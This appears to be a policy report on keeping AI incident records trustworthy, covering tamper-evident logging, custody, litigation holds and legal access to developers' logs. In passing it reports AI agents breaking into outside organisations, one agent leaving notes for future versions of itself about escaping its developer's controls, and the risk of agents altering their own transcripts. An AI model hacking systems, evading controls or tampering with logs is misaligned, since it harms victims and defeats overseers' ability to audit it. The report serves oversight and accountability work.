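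The laws also don't prescribe a test of whether developers' records are complete. The closest substitute they offer is reporting by other people. In all three states, members of the public can report incidents, which gives the agency some records that no developer wrote. California and Illinois also protect employees who work on incident risks if they report serious dangers or violations, but MultiState notes that New York left whistleblower protections out of its final Act. These routes depend on somebody noticing a problem, and two of the organisations that Claude entered had not noticed.

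### How much more to require

The argument for wider duties starts from the fact that voluntary disclosure is uneven. California's legislature found that not all developers were reporting consistently or in enough detail to protect the public. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the state's approach as structured transparency, which builds evidence for later regulation without halting the technology. The public will see little of that evidence at first. California's first annual incident report is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, and will contain only anonymised totals and summaries.

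However many documents developers produce, someone still needs to check them. The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents independent verification as the bill's main advance, because earlier laws relied on what developers wrote about themselves. The Daily Herald reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. According to DLA Piper, a bipartisan draft bill in Congress, the Great American AI Act, also contemplates independent audits.

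Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) reports that several trade associations opposed even SB 53. Hochul objected that the first version of the RAISE Act imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". That is a fair complaint about the duty that left developers to guess how much detail an outsider would need to repeat a test. Instead of deleting that duty, New York could have listed what to record, such as the model snapshot, settings, tasks, answers and scoring program.

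An audit's cost depends heavily on what the auditor examines. Gomez and colleagues conclude that audits of a model's behaviour are the most expensive, need scarce specialists and go out of date fastest. Audits of the systems around the model, which include checking whether the logs capture the relevant events, cost less and stay useful longer. They also cite 2024 data showing a major model release roughly every 110 days. At that pace, an annual audit would cover about three releases, and its findings on the earliest could come too late to affect decisions about using that model. A legislature worried about cost would do better to start with audits of the logging system.

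Security is a more serious objection, because detailed records of tests on weapons or hacking could help an attacker who stole them. Gomez and colleagues suggest giving auditors different levels of access, time limits and secure rooms for reading sensitive material. Trade secrets need similar protection. But both concerns are mainly reasons to limit who may see a record and how many copies exist, and are weaker reasons for letting a developer delete the only copy.

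User data is different because keeping it can do harm. A full conversation log can contain medical details, passwords or a company's plans, and the longer a developer keeps its logs, the more a thief can steal. That is a good reason to keep customers' conversations for only a short time. It applies much less to internal tests, which involve no customers, and the break-ins disclosed in July all came from tests. A duty to keep test transcripts for several years would have covered those break-ins without storing customers' chats, although some of the transcripts may contain data taken from the victims and would need protection too.

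## Custody of the records and detection of changes

A duty to keep test transcripts achieves little if the developer can edit them undetected. Software can make a log tamper-evident, meaning that an auditor can detect later changes. This works against the developer itself only if someone else holds a copy of the log, or at least its hashes.

### Building a tamper-evident log

The techniques are decades old. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces the linking of hashes to work by Haber and Stornetta on timestamps. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, later applied similar methods across the internet. For a log of 1,048,576 actions by an AI agent, the method has five steps:

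1. The logging program hashes each entry. It first writes the entry in a fixed format, because the same facts in a different order would give a different hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, returns 32 bytes whatever the length of the entry.
2. The program links each entry to the one before. Link 1 is the hash of a row of zeros followed by entry 1, link 2 is the hash of link 1 followed by entry 2, and so on. In symbols, linkⱼ = H(linkⱼ₋₁ ‖ entryⱼ), where H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings.
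3. The program builds a Merkle tree. It joins the entries' hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which gives 524,288 new hashes. It then pairs those, and after 20 rounds a single hash remains, called the root.
4. The developer signs the root with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm the signature.
5. The developer lodges the signed root with another party, along with the number of entries and the time. This is the checkpoint.

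Each link depends on every earlier entry, so the last link can be used to check the whole log. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (Kao, 2026) proves that two different logs cannot end in the same link unless somebody has found two different inputs with the same hash. For logs of equal length, the proof works backwards from the last link. If the last links match, either their inputs also match or two different inputs have the same hash. If the inputs match, the last entries and the links before them are identical, and the same reasoning applies one step earlier. Two different logs that end in the same link must therefore contain two different inputs with the same hash at some step. Nobody is known to have found such a pair for SHA-256.

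The chain is an inefficient way to prove that a single entry is in the log, because the auditor has to rehash every later entry to reach the last link. With the tree, the developer can prove that entry 500 is there by supplying the entry and just 20 hashes. The auditor hashes entry 500 and combines the result with the hash of entry 499, then with the hash that covers entries 497 and 498, then with the one for entries 501 to 504, and so on up to the hash for the second half of the log. The final hash should equal the signed root.

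The 20 hashes take up 20 × 32 = 640 bytes, and the auditor sees no entry except number 500. Doubling the log adds one hash to the proof. For a log of the 481 million transcripts in Anthropic's widened search, a proof would need 29 hashes, or 928 bytes. Some designs need longer proofs, but these are still small. *Right to History* (2026) cites one that needs 3 KB for 80 million events.

### Altering entry 500

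Suppose an employee changes one word in entry 500 and nothing else. The entry's hash no longer fits link 500, and the 20 hashes above it in the tree, including the root, are also wrong. An auditor who recalculates the chain will find the first mismatch at entry 500.

A developer that holds both the log and the signing key can hide the change much better. It can edit the entry, recalculate the 1,048,077 links from there to the end, rebuild the tree and sign the new root, so that every check within the log passes. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, built and signed a tree for 100,000 records in 97 milliseconds on an Apple computer, so rebuilding and signing the tree for a million entries would take about a second.

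However, the new root differs from the old one, so a regulator that received the old checkpoint at the time can compare the two and see that the log has changed. A timestamping service, which signs a hash together with the time, can serve the same purpose. *Mandato* (2026) notes that under EU law, timestamps from officially qualified providers carry a presumption of integrity.

A mismatched root does not show which entry changed, but daily checkpoints would narrow the search to one day's entries. They would also limit the developer to rewriting about that many entries undetected, because a checkpoint protects only the entries before it. Someone has to watch for late checkpoints, since a developer with something to hide could delay the next one.

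A developer could also keep two versions of the log and send its auditor a checkpoint from one and the regulator a checkpoint from the other, and both would look valid. The recipients can catch this by comparing checkpoints, or several independent witnesses can sign each checkpoint before anyone accepts it, as in *NovaFabric*. *AIREP* (Abak, 2026) warns that two witnesses with different keys may still be the same company, so whoever checks the log has to decide which witnesses count as independent. The checker should also get the developer's public key from somewhere other than the log, because a forger could supply a false log with a matching key.

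### A test of the full method

In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) combined these steps in a prototype and measured what each one added. The prototype sends its checkpoints to a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls. In their own tests, they edited and deleted entries at ten positions in an artificial log of 10,000 events. The chain alone exposed the changes at nine positions but missed those at the last entry, because there was no later entry to reveal them. With the tree, they detected the changes at all ten.

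When the researchers produced a second, internally consistent version of the log, as a developer would by rebuilding its chain, neither the chain nor the tree exposed it. Only the outside checkpoints did, in all ten cases.

Recording an event took a median of about 48 microseconds and used 512 bytes, so a log of 1,048,576 entries would fill about 537 megabytes. With a checkpoint every 100 events, the researchers estimated blockchain fees per 100,000 events of $2.30 on a cheap secondary network and $6,885 on Ethereum's main network. They did not test alternatives such as a timestamping service. A blockchain is most useful when the parties cannot agree on a custodian, as may happen between rival states. A regulator that already deals with a developer can instead receive the checkpoints directly.

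The prototype records the action a model proposed, who approved it, what ran and what changed, but not the model's written reasoning. Bindschaedler and colleagues cite privacy, intellectual property and contracts that may forbid such logging, among other concerns. The omission is still serious for AI incidents, because such reasoning was some of the most revealing evidence about the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July. A developer worried about secrecy could put a hash of the reasoning in the log and store the text separately.

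### Missing, false and lost entries

An action that nobody logged leaves no gap in the hash chain, as with Zhao's email agent. A false entry also passes every check because, as Abak points out, anyone with a valid key can sign a false report. If an AI agent alters its transcript before the logging program hashes it, the chain will protect the altered version.

A program can lose entries even if no one tampers with it. Many programs hold new entries in memory before writing them to disk, and a crash in between erases them. Beshane measured how much a program slows down when it waits for each entry to reach the disk before replying. The program handled about 27,193 requests a second without waiting, but only about 242 when it waited each time. The median delay rose from 0.14 to 16 milliseconds. This hardly matters for an agent that takes several seconds over each step, but it could be a serious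 problem for a service with thousands of customers a second.

Beshane's program also gives the requester a signed receipt, which states whether the entry had reached the disk. Whoever holds the receipt can later demand the matching entry, so an outside tester who keeps these receipts can check part of the log without the developer's help. Beshane's measurements are one author's work on one computer. They deserve some caution, because Beshane says an earlier paper on the system claimed performance that the released prototype did not reproduce.

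Heavy load can also cause log data to be lost. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) describes Nitro, a system that logs a computer's low-level operations. Nitro adds each entry to a running code that it calculates with a secret key, then immediately overwrites the key with a new one. An intruder who later takes over the machine cannot forge the earlier codes, but an auditor who kept the starting key can recalculate them. In the team's own seven stress tests, an older tamper-evident system lost between 31% and 98% of its log data, while Nitro lost at most 2.2%. The workloads were extreme, so losses in ordinary use should be lower.

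Nitro protects the log against an intruder, which could include an AI agent that takes control of the machine. It offers much less protection against the developer, which controls the machine from the beginning and could copy the starting key.

### Who should hold the records

The main candidates to hold the records are the developer, its cloud provider, an auditor, a regulator and an escrow agent (a neutral party that holds a deposit and releases it on agreed conditions). Any comparison of them is rough because much depends on the contract.

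| Custodian | Independence | Security | Cost | Readiness to produce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | None | Often strong, with no extra copy to steal | Lowest | Fast if willing, slow if not |
| Cloud provider | Partial, since the developer is a customer | Strong against outsiders, but the developer may be able to delete files | Low if the files are already there | Good, unless it cannot decrypt the files |
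| Auditor | Moderate, since the developer usually pays | Varies, and few auditors specialise in storage | High | Good, and it can explain the files |
| Escrow agent | Good if the developer cannot withdraw deposits | Good if the files are encrypted | Moderate | Depends on the release terms |
| Regulator | Strong, though the developer may distrust an opponent in a dispute | Varies, and one break-in could expose many developers | High, and falls on the public | Immediate for itself, slower for others |

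Dividing the work among three parties avoids most of these weaknesses. The developer can keep the working copy, an escrow agent can hold a complete encrypted copy, and the regulator can receive the checkpoints. The developer then cannot alter the escrowed copy, and the agent cannot read it. The regulator can detect changes to either copy without storing any secrets.

### Encrypted deposits and hashes alone

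Secret sharing splits the key to an encrypted deposit so that neither the developer nor the regulator holds all of it alone. A developer with the only key could refuse to open the deposit, and if only the regulator had the key, a single leak would expose everything.

Suppose the key is 42. A program picks a random slope, say 10, and draws the line y = 42 + 10x. The developer receives the point (1, 52), the auditor (2, 62) and the regulator (3, 72). Any two of them can combine their points to find the line, which crosses the vertical axis at 42. One point is not enough, because a line through it could cross the axis anywhere. Real systems apply the same idea to very large numbers, with a form of arithmetic that makes a single point useless.

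The auditor and the regulator can then open the deposit together even if the developer objects, but neither can do it alone. The arrangement fails if any two of the three parties collude or lose their shares.

An auditor cannot tell from outside whether an encrypted deposit contains the right files, so the auditor needs to have a random sample opened soon after each deposit and compare it with the checkpoint. Opening a whole deposit to read a few transcripts would reveal far more than necessary. In Agent Flight Recorder, each event has its own key, derived from a key for its batch, so the developer can release only the keys for the sampled events. But anyone who obtains the batch key can read the whole batch.

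Depositing only hashes costs almost nothing and usually reveals nothing about the records. It lets an outsider confirm that a transcript handed over later is the one that existed on the day of the deposit. If an entry can only be "approved" or "refused", though, anyone can hash both words and see which one matches, so the developer should add a random value before hashing. The greater weakness is that nobody can recover a lost transcript from its hash. Hashes may be enough for routine logs, but transcripts of tests for dangerous abilities justify a full deposit.

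### The precedent from stockbroking

American broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for themselves or their customers, already work under detailed custody rules. Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) used to require them to keep electronic records in a form that nobody could rewrite or erase. The SEC (2022) then let them keep a full audit trail instead, and firms had to comply with the amended rule by May 2023.

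The SEC staff guide *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023) lists what the audit trail must show: every change and deletion, the date and time of each action, the person responsible where applicable, and any other information a regulator would need to trust the record and recreate the original.

Suppose an AI developer followed the same rule, and an engineer wanted to remove a password from a test transcript a week after the test. If the storage is unalterable, she leaves the original alone and saves a clean version as a separate file. If the system keeps an audit trail instead, she can edit the transcript, but the system records her name, the time and the deleted passage. The password remains stored either way, so the developer also has to restrict who can see it.

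The rule also covers firms that fail to produce their records. An unaffiliated third party must file a signed promise to give regulators the information they need, and to download the records if the firm does not. Since the amendments, a senior executive with access to the records can file the promise instead. The executive can appoint up to two officers as substitutes and up to three specialists to help. The SEC had first proposed to replace the third party entirely. An executive may be able to produce the records quickly, but is not independent of the firm.

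A cloud provider can make a weaker promise, not to obstruct regulators and to help them reach the records "within [its] ability", but only if the firm can access its records without the provider's help. If the firm has to ask the provider to decrypt them first, the provider must make the fuller promise to supply copies itself.

None of these requirements makes a firm deposit hashes with an outside party, so a firm with full control of its systems might rewrite both a record and its audit trail. A version for AI developers should require outside checkpoints and an unaffiliated third party.

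The SEC's recordkeeping rule for brokers has been moving the other way. According to FINRA's chart *Exchange Act Rule 17a-4 Amendments* (2022), the SEC eliminated an escrow option. The industry group SIFMA now wants the SEC to stop requiring promises from third parties such as cloud providers. WatersTechnology's *Are recordkeeping rules ripe for updates?* reports that the rule is back on the SEC's agenda for 2026.

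### Flight recorders

Aircraft carry flight recorders in housings built to survive a crash. After an accident, official investigators normally take possession of the recorders and control the read-out, so the airline cannot choose which data the investigators see. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) cites flight recorders as a precedent for permanent records about AI systems.

Agent Flight Recorder lacks both protections, despite its name, because it is software on the operator's own machines and the operator holds the decryption keys. A closer equivalent to a flight recorder would be write-once storage, kept in a locked cabinet at the data centre with a second copy elsewhere, that only outside investigators could open after an incident.

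### A model custody record

Once somebody copies records out of a log for an investigation, a custody record documents where the copies came from and who has held them. This example is invented:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| What | 12,400 transcripts of test T on model snapshot S, 1–31 March 2026, with an index that lists each file's hash |
| Collected by | The developer's log engineer, with the outside auditor watching |
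| When | 2 June 2026, 09:10–10:45 UTC |
| How | Read-only export of every file labelled "test T", with the search query attached |
| Hashes (SHA-256, shortened) | Index: 3f9a…c21e. Encrypted package of all files: 5c27…90ab |
| Match with the log | All files match the checkpoint that the regulator received on 1 April |
| Known gaps | The logging service was down on 14 March, 02:00–02:17 |

| Transfer (UTC) | From and to | Method and purpose | Hash on arrival |
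|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June, 11:40 | Engineer to auditor | Encrypted drive by hand, for checking | Package and index match |
| 3 June, 15:20 | Auditor to escrow agent | Upload of the encrypted package, for safekeeping | Package matches |
| 20 June, 10:05 | Escrow agent to regulator | Download of the encrypted package, for an investigation | Package matches, and index matches after decryption |
| 24 June, 14:30 | Regulator to a victim's lawyer | Redacted copy of 3 transcripts, for disclosure | New hash, 81d0…7be4, matches |

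Each recipient calculates the hash of the files before signing for them. If it does not match the recorded hash, the recipient rejects the copy and asks for another from the last holder whose copy matched. A redacted copy has its own hash, so that nobody mistakes the redactions for tampering.

The record should include the search query because a perfect history of transfers cannot make up for an incomplete search, such as Anthropic's in July. An outsider who had the query could have asked about the transcripts the search left out.

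## Preserving records once a dispute is foreseeable

A custody record is of little use if the files no longer exist. The AI statutes protect few transcripts, but American courts impose a broader preservation duty. A party that can foresee a lawsuit must keep the records relevant to it, even if no statute mentions them.

### When the duty begins

The duty to preserve records can begin before anyone sues or even sends a threatening letter. In *Fujitsu v. Federal Express* (2001), the federal appeals court that covers New York held that the duty arises once a party knows that evidence is relevant to litigation, or should have known that it may be relevant to a future case. California's Court of Appeal held in *Victor Valley Union High School District v. Superior Court* (2023) that a lawsuit must be probable or likely to arise from the event, not just a remote possibility. If a remote possibility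 were enough, an AI developer could never delete any records, because someone might always sue it.

OpenAI could surely foresee a dispute over the Hugging Face break-in by 21 July 2026, when it disclosed the attack. A court could find that the dispute was foreseeable earlier, when staff first understood what had happened.

The duty covers relevant records that the developer holds or can obtain, including files on a cloud provider's machines. It is separate from statutory retention periods. If a statute lets a company delete a log after six months, but someone threatens an American lawsuit in the fifth month, the company has to keep the log. The committee that drafted the current federal rule on lost electronic records explained in 2015 that a company that breaks a statutory retention rule has not necessarily breached its duty in a particular lawsuit.

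Companies carry out the duty through a litigation hold. Under *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* (2003), a company must suspend its routine destruction of documents and make sure relevant ones survive. Lawyers tell the staff involved what to keep, but engineers also have to find and switch off each automatic deletion job, such as a program that erases logs every night. They have to copy anything about to be lost and record what they copied and when. Later, they need to check that a software update has not switched deletion back on.

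### What disappears first

Records of an AI incident disappear at very different speeds. This table lists them roughly from fastest to slowest, though every company sets its own retention schedules.

| Record | Why it disappears | How to save it |
|---|---|---|
| Memory and temporary files of the machines that ran an agent | The system resets the machine when the run ends | Copy the machine before anyone shuts it down or reuses it |
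| Network logs and monitoring alerts | Programs delete them after days or weeks to save space | Switch off deletion and export the relevant period |
| Customer conversations | Users delete them, and the company then erases its copies | Save the affected accounts, or a random sample |
| Staff messages | Apps delete them automatically, and some are on personal phones | Change the settings and copy the phones |
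| Prompts and scorer code | Engineers edit them for the next test | Save the exact versions that ran |
| Model snapshots | The files are huge, so engineers discard intermediate versions | Keep the snapshot involved, with its settings and tools |

An investigator needs the transcript to see what the model did, and the model snapshot to test why. With that snapshot and the original prompt and tools, she can change one sentence of the instructions, run the test a hundred times and see whether the behaviour stops. She can't recreate a lost transcript this way, because a model's output is partly random.

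Staff messages matter when the dispute depends on who knew what. In October 2026, a federal judge in California called Apple's worries about preserving some evidence in its trade-secret case against OpenAI "well-taken", according to Schliep's *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case* (2026). The judge gave Apple access to private messages that OpenAI employees had sent on the chat app LINE, according to Cadena 3's *Un juez ordena a OpenAI entregar documentos de contratación*. A legal hold limited to the company's own systems would not have covered those messages.

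Some records are deleted before anyone can foresee a dispute. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, by Cen, Ismael and Zheng, describes a Canadian case about Chinook, a tool that displays visa applicants' details to immigration officers. The applicant could not get the Chinook spreadsheets because the authorities deleted them daily. An applicant who learns of a refusal a week later cannot request such a file in time, so only a minimum retention period set in advance would help.

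### The attorneys general's letter to OpenAI

In early August 2026, 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about the break-in, as Mack reported in *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records* (2026). They asked the company to preserve all potentially relevant documents, data and information, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* adds communications to the list. The states also asked OpenAI to protect whistleblowers and to stop the kind of testing that had led to the break-in until it could show it could run such tests safely.

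*15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026) reports that the demand extended to any notes the agent had left "for future versions of itself" about escaping OpenAI's controls. This item was unusual, and an ordinary hold could easily miss such notes. Lawyers searching employees' mailboxes would not find a file in the agent's own workspace, and an engineer who reset the workspace would erase it.

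The letter's main legal effect is to prove that OpenAI had notice of a possible investigation. If relevant logs disappeared in September, OpenAI could not plausibly claim that it had not expected one. The letter was not a court order, so no court could punish OpenAI merely for ignoring it. Federal criminal law is a stronger deterrent. Anyone who destroys records to obstruct a federal investigation, even one that has not begun, faces up to 20 years in prison.

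A preservation letter covering everything "potentially relevant" leaves the company to decide what that means. The sender can reduce this discretion by naming the test runs, model snapshots, agent workspaces, scorer code and staff channels to be kept, and by asking the company to confirm in writing the date it suspended deletion.

The states soon went from making requests to issuing subpoenas. Scripps News reported that Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI later in August, and Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* reports that California did too. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in state court, according to the Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about safety and that its lack of transparency conceals the full extent of its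 violations. OpenAI responds that it has published detailed technical and independent reports. The article contains no accusation that OpenAI destroyed records. California's own rules would govern such an accusation, because the federal rule on lost data applies only in federal courts.

### The fight over ChatGPT's logs

The New York Times sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they had copied millions of its articles to build AI models and that ChatGPT sometimes repeated those articles to users. Other publishers brought similar cases. ChatGPT's stored conversations, known as output logs, could show how often it repeated publishers' articles, but OpenAI normally erased a conversation within about 30 days of the user deleting it.

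The publishers, who call themselves the News Plaintiffs (2026), gave their side of the story in a motion for sanctions filed in July. The Times asked OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT's output in January 2024. A year later, the publishers asked the court to order OpenAI to do so. OpenAI replied that it had no existing way to save only the conversations that mentioned their work. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered it to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" from then on. Three days later, in *Order*, Wang (2025) rejected OpenAI's request to reconsider but left it free to try again.

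The order covered millions of people uninvolved in the lawsuit, including those who had asked OpenAI to delete their chats. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that it set a bad precedent, and OpenAI (2025) proposed what it called a privacy-conscious alternative. In June, District Judge Sidney Stein kept the order in force, according to Law360.

In October 2025, Wang approved an agreement between the parties that narrowed the order. OpenAI's general duty to save newly deleted chats ended on 26 September, but it still had to keep the logs it had already set aside and continue saving those of certain accounts that the publishers identified. The law firm Duane Morris, in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, sees an opportunity for companies to propose proportionate limits themselves.

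Preserving a chat overrides the user's request to delete it and leaves a file that a later litigant could obtain, even though preservation alone does not show the chat to the other side. A random sample of the chats due for deletion would have been a better compromise from the start. Suppose ChatGPT repeated an article in one conversation in 100,000. A random sample of 20 million would contain about 200 cases, enough to estimate the rate to within about 14%. The sample has to include deleted chats, though, because people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall may have been more likely to delete their chats.

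The publishers first asked for 120 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million as a first step. OpenAI was to remove names and other personal details from them. It then proposed to hand over only the conversations its own search found relevant. In November 2025, Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample. OpenAI (2025) argued in a letter that earlier rulings had dealt with preserving logs and that producing them was a new question. Its head of security, Dane Stuckey, told users that their conversations "should not become collateral in a dispute over online content access", as Soni reported in *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*.

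Wang did not change her mind, so the company turned to Stein. In a December filing, OpenAI (2025) argued that disclosure on this scale was disproportionate to the needs of the case. Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. According to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*, he found that Wang had adequately weighed users' privacy against relevance. The safeguards for users were the limit of 20 million logs, the de-identification and a court order restricting how the publishers could use the material. Stein also reasoned that users had a weaker claim to privacy than people whose calls the government had wiretapped, because users had voluntarily given their conversations to OpenAI.

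In December, OpenAI delivered the sample with more than 19 billion redactions, over a thousand per conversation by Wang's estimate. It supplied a more readable version on 22 January, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence. In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it began filtering out repeated articles and books, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

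### What the publishers allege and what the judge has found

The July 2026 motion accuses OpenAI of destroying logs and lying about its ability to search them. The table gives Wang's remarks as the News Plaintiffs quote them.

| Issue | What the publishers allege | What Wang has said |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion after 13 May 2025 | OpenAI considered the preservation order, decided that compliance would be hard and took no steps | In February 2026 she called compliance an "ongoing issue", which is not a finding of a breach |
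| Redactions | OpenAI built a special tool to obstruct the publishers | She called the first version of the sample "unusable" |
| Searching the logs | OpenAI had search tools, and had assembled 78 million de-identified chats by June 2023 | She has made no finding that OpenAI lied |
| OpenAI's witness | His poor answers were part of a pattern of concealment | She found that objections and poor answers had frustrated his questioning and ordered a second session, but said the cause was unclear |

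OpenAI denies that it broke the order or misrepresented its ability to search (Moreno, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*, 2026). It calls the disputed conduct routine for heavily litigated cases (Mealey's, *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion*, 2026). The court appears not to have ruled on the sanctions motion as of mid-November 2026. The copyright claims are also undecided, although the Times has asked for judgment without a trial, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft director called AI scraping 'the largest theft of labor'*.

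The allegation about search tools also matters for users' privacy. Wang's order was broad partly because OpenAI said it could not pick out the relevant chats. If the publishers are right that it could, a much narrower order might have been possible, and OpenAI's own statements exposed its users to the broader one.

### When a court can punish the loss of records

Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs lost electronic records. It applies only if a party had a duty to preserve a record, lost it by failing to take reasonable steps to protect it, and cannot restore or replace it. If those conditions are met, the rule sets separate tests for prejudice and intent.

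If the loss damages the other side's ability to make its case, the judge may order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice". The judge might let the jury hear about the loss, or stop the party that lost the records from using what survived.

A judge may impose harsher measures only after finding that the party intended to deprive the other side of the information. The judge may then presume that the lost records were unfavourable, tell the jury that it may or must do so, or decide the whole case against the party. These presumptions are called adverse inferences. The federal appeals court for New York confirmed in *Hoffer v. Tellone* (2025) that even gross carelessness does not justify them.

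The publishers want both kinds of remedy. They ask the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample of 20 million conversations, and prejudice would be enough for that. They say that OpenAI replaced over a million of the chosen conversations because it had deleted the originals, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. In their motion, they put the total at 10% of the sample, though the deletions account for about 5% and the processing error for less than 4%.

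A loss of about 9% would not distort the sample much by itself. Even if the missing conversations repeated articles twice as often as the rest, omitting them would understate the overall rate by only about 8%. OpenAI allegedly deleted far more conversations before anyone drew the sample, and that loss could matter more because nobody can now tell how they differed from the ones that remain.

The publishers also want the judge to tell the jury that OpenAI deleted billions of logs, and to treat it as established that the logs showed substantial copying. Rule 37(e) requires proof of intent for that. OpenAI has an innocent explanation for many of the deletions, because users had requested them, but that explanation is much weaker for anything it erased after 13 May 2025.

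Because of the preservation order, the publishers can also seek sanctions under Rule 37(b), which covers disobedience to court orders. Under that rule, the judge can treat disputed facts as established without finding an intent to deprive. A party that fears deletion therefore has good reason to seek an order early instead of relying on a letter. The publishers also invoke the court's general power to punish misconduct, but the drafters of Rule 37(e) wrote that the rule bars courts from relying on that power for lost electronic data.

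Sanctions can also hurt a party that deleted nothing. Microsoft opposes the sanctions motion against OpenAI because it fears "significant spillover prejudice" (Whitford, 2026, *Microsoft joins OpenAI in opposing US sanctions motion against ChatGPT maker*). A jury told to assume that ChatGPT copied articles would probably hold that against Microsoft too, as OpenAI's partner.

### Tesla's recovered crash data

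Data that a company reports as missing may still exist. In April 2019, a Tesla with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on hit a parked vehicle in Key Largo, Florida, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo. In the resulting lawsuit, *Benavides v. Tesla*, the company maintained that it did not have a key set of data from the crash.

An expert working for the plaintiffs recovered data from the car's Autopilot computer. The data showed that the car had sent a package of crash data to Tesla's servers within minutes of the impact and then deleted its own copy. Tesla later acknowledged that the package was on its servers. The plaintiffs accused the company of hiding it, and Tesla denied concealing it deliberately.

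In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash and awarded about $243 million against it, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal. The verdict was about the car and Tesla's responsibility for the crash, and the jury did not have to decide whether the company had deliberately hidden or destroyed data.

Rule 37(e) does not cover data that someone recovers, although a judge can still punish a party for withholding it. In an AI case, the developer's opponent should therefore ask for the disks of the machines that ran the model as well as the exported logs, and ask which other systems received a copy. Deleted files often survive until new ones overwrite them, so the developer should stop using the disks at once. Recovery is less likely on rented cloud machines, because the provider may already have given the space to another customer.

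### The European presumptions

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, counts software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive still covers older products.

Suppose a family buys an AI assistant in 2027 and it wipes their photo archive. Under Article 9, the family must first present enough facts and evidence to make their claim plausible. The court can then order the company to disclose the relevant evidence "at its disposal", such as the assistant's logs. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets.

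Article 10 normally requires the family to prove that the assistant was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. If the company fails to disclose evidence as ordered, the court must presume that the assistant was defective. The family need not show that the company meant to hide anything, so the presumption is much easier to obtain than an adverse inference under Rule 37(e). The court must also presume that the defect caused the damage if the damage is of a kind typical of that defect. The company can try to rebut either presumption.

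If the company deleted the logs on its usual 30-day schedule before the family complained, it can argue that it had no logs "at its disposal" to disclose and that the presumption therefore does not apply. National courts will have to decide whether to accept that argument. The family could instead rely on another part of Article 10, which covers claimants who face excessive difficulties because of technical complexity. They would still have to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, was likely, which is hard without logs.

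Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, damage to property they do not use exclusively for work, or loss of data they do not use professionally. A company in Hugging Face's position therefore could not use the directive's presumptions against the developer whose agents broke in.

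## Obtaining access to records the developer holds

Even if records survive, an outsider needs access to use them. She may get it through an agreement with the developer, a contract, a statute, or the compulsory powers of a court or government agency.

### The legal routes

| Route | Who can use it | What it reaches | If the developer refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary agreement | Anyone the developer accepts | Whatever the developer offers | No legal consequence |
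| Contract | Customers and business partners | What the contract names, such as logs of the customer's own use | The customer can sue for breach |
| Statutory audit (Illinois, from 2028) | The auditor the developer hires | Materials reasonably necessary for the audit | The auditor can report it, and the state may seek a penalty |
| Investigative subpoena | Attorneys general and some federal agencies | Documents and often written answers or testimony | The agency asks a court to enforce it |
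| Court discovery | Parties to a lawsuit | Relevant and proportionate material, with a chance to test or sample it | The judge can order production and punish disobedience |
| AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | European Commission | Documentation, further information and access to the model | A fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

Voluntary access is usually the fastest. Anthropic let METR see transcripts and talk to employees without being ordered to. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers embed outside evaluators in their companies. He committed Anthropic to doing so, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator who finds a puzzling log entry can ask the engineer who wrote the logging program, which is much harder for a lawyer who has only the documents. But a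 pledge gives the evaluator no right to stay, so one who expects to publish something damaging needs a contract that fixes how long the access lasts.

Customers have the most bargaining power before they sign a contract. A hospital buying an AI assistant could require the developer to keep the logs for three years and deliver them within ten days of an incident. This right to the logs would also help an injured patient who sues the hospital. Cen and colleagues point out that a developer that is not a party to the lawsuit has stronger protection against demands for evidence. But American courts generally treat files as under a party's control if it has a legal right to obtain them, so the patient could demand the logs from the hospital.

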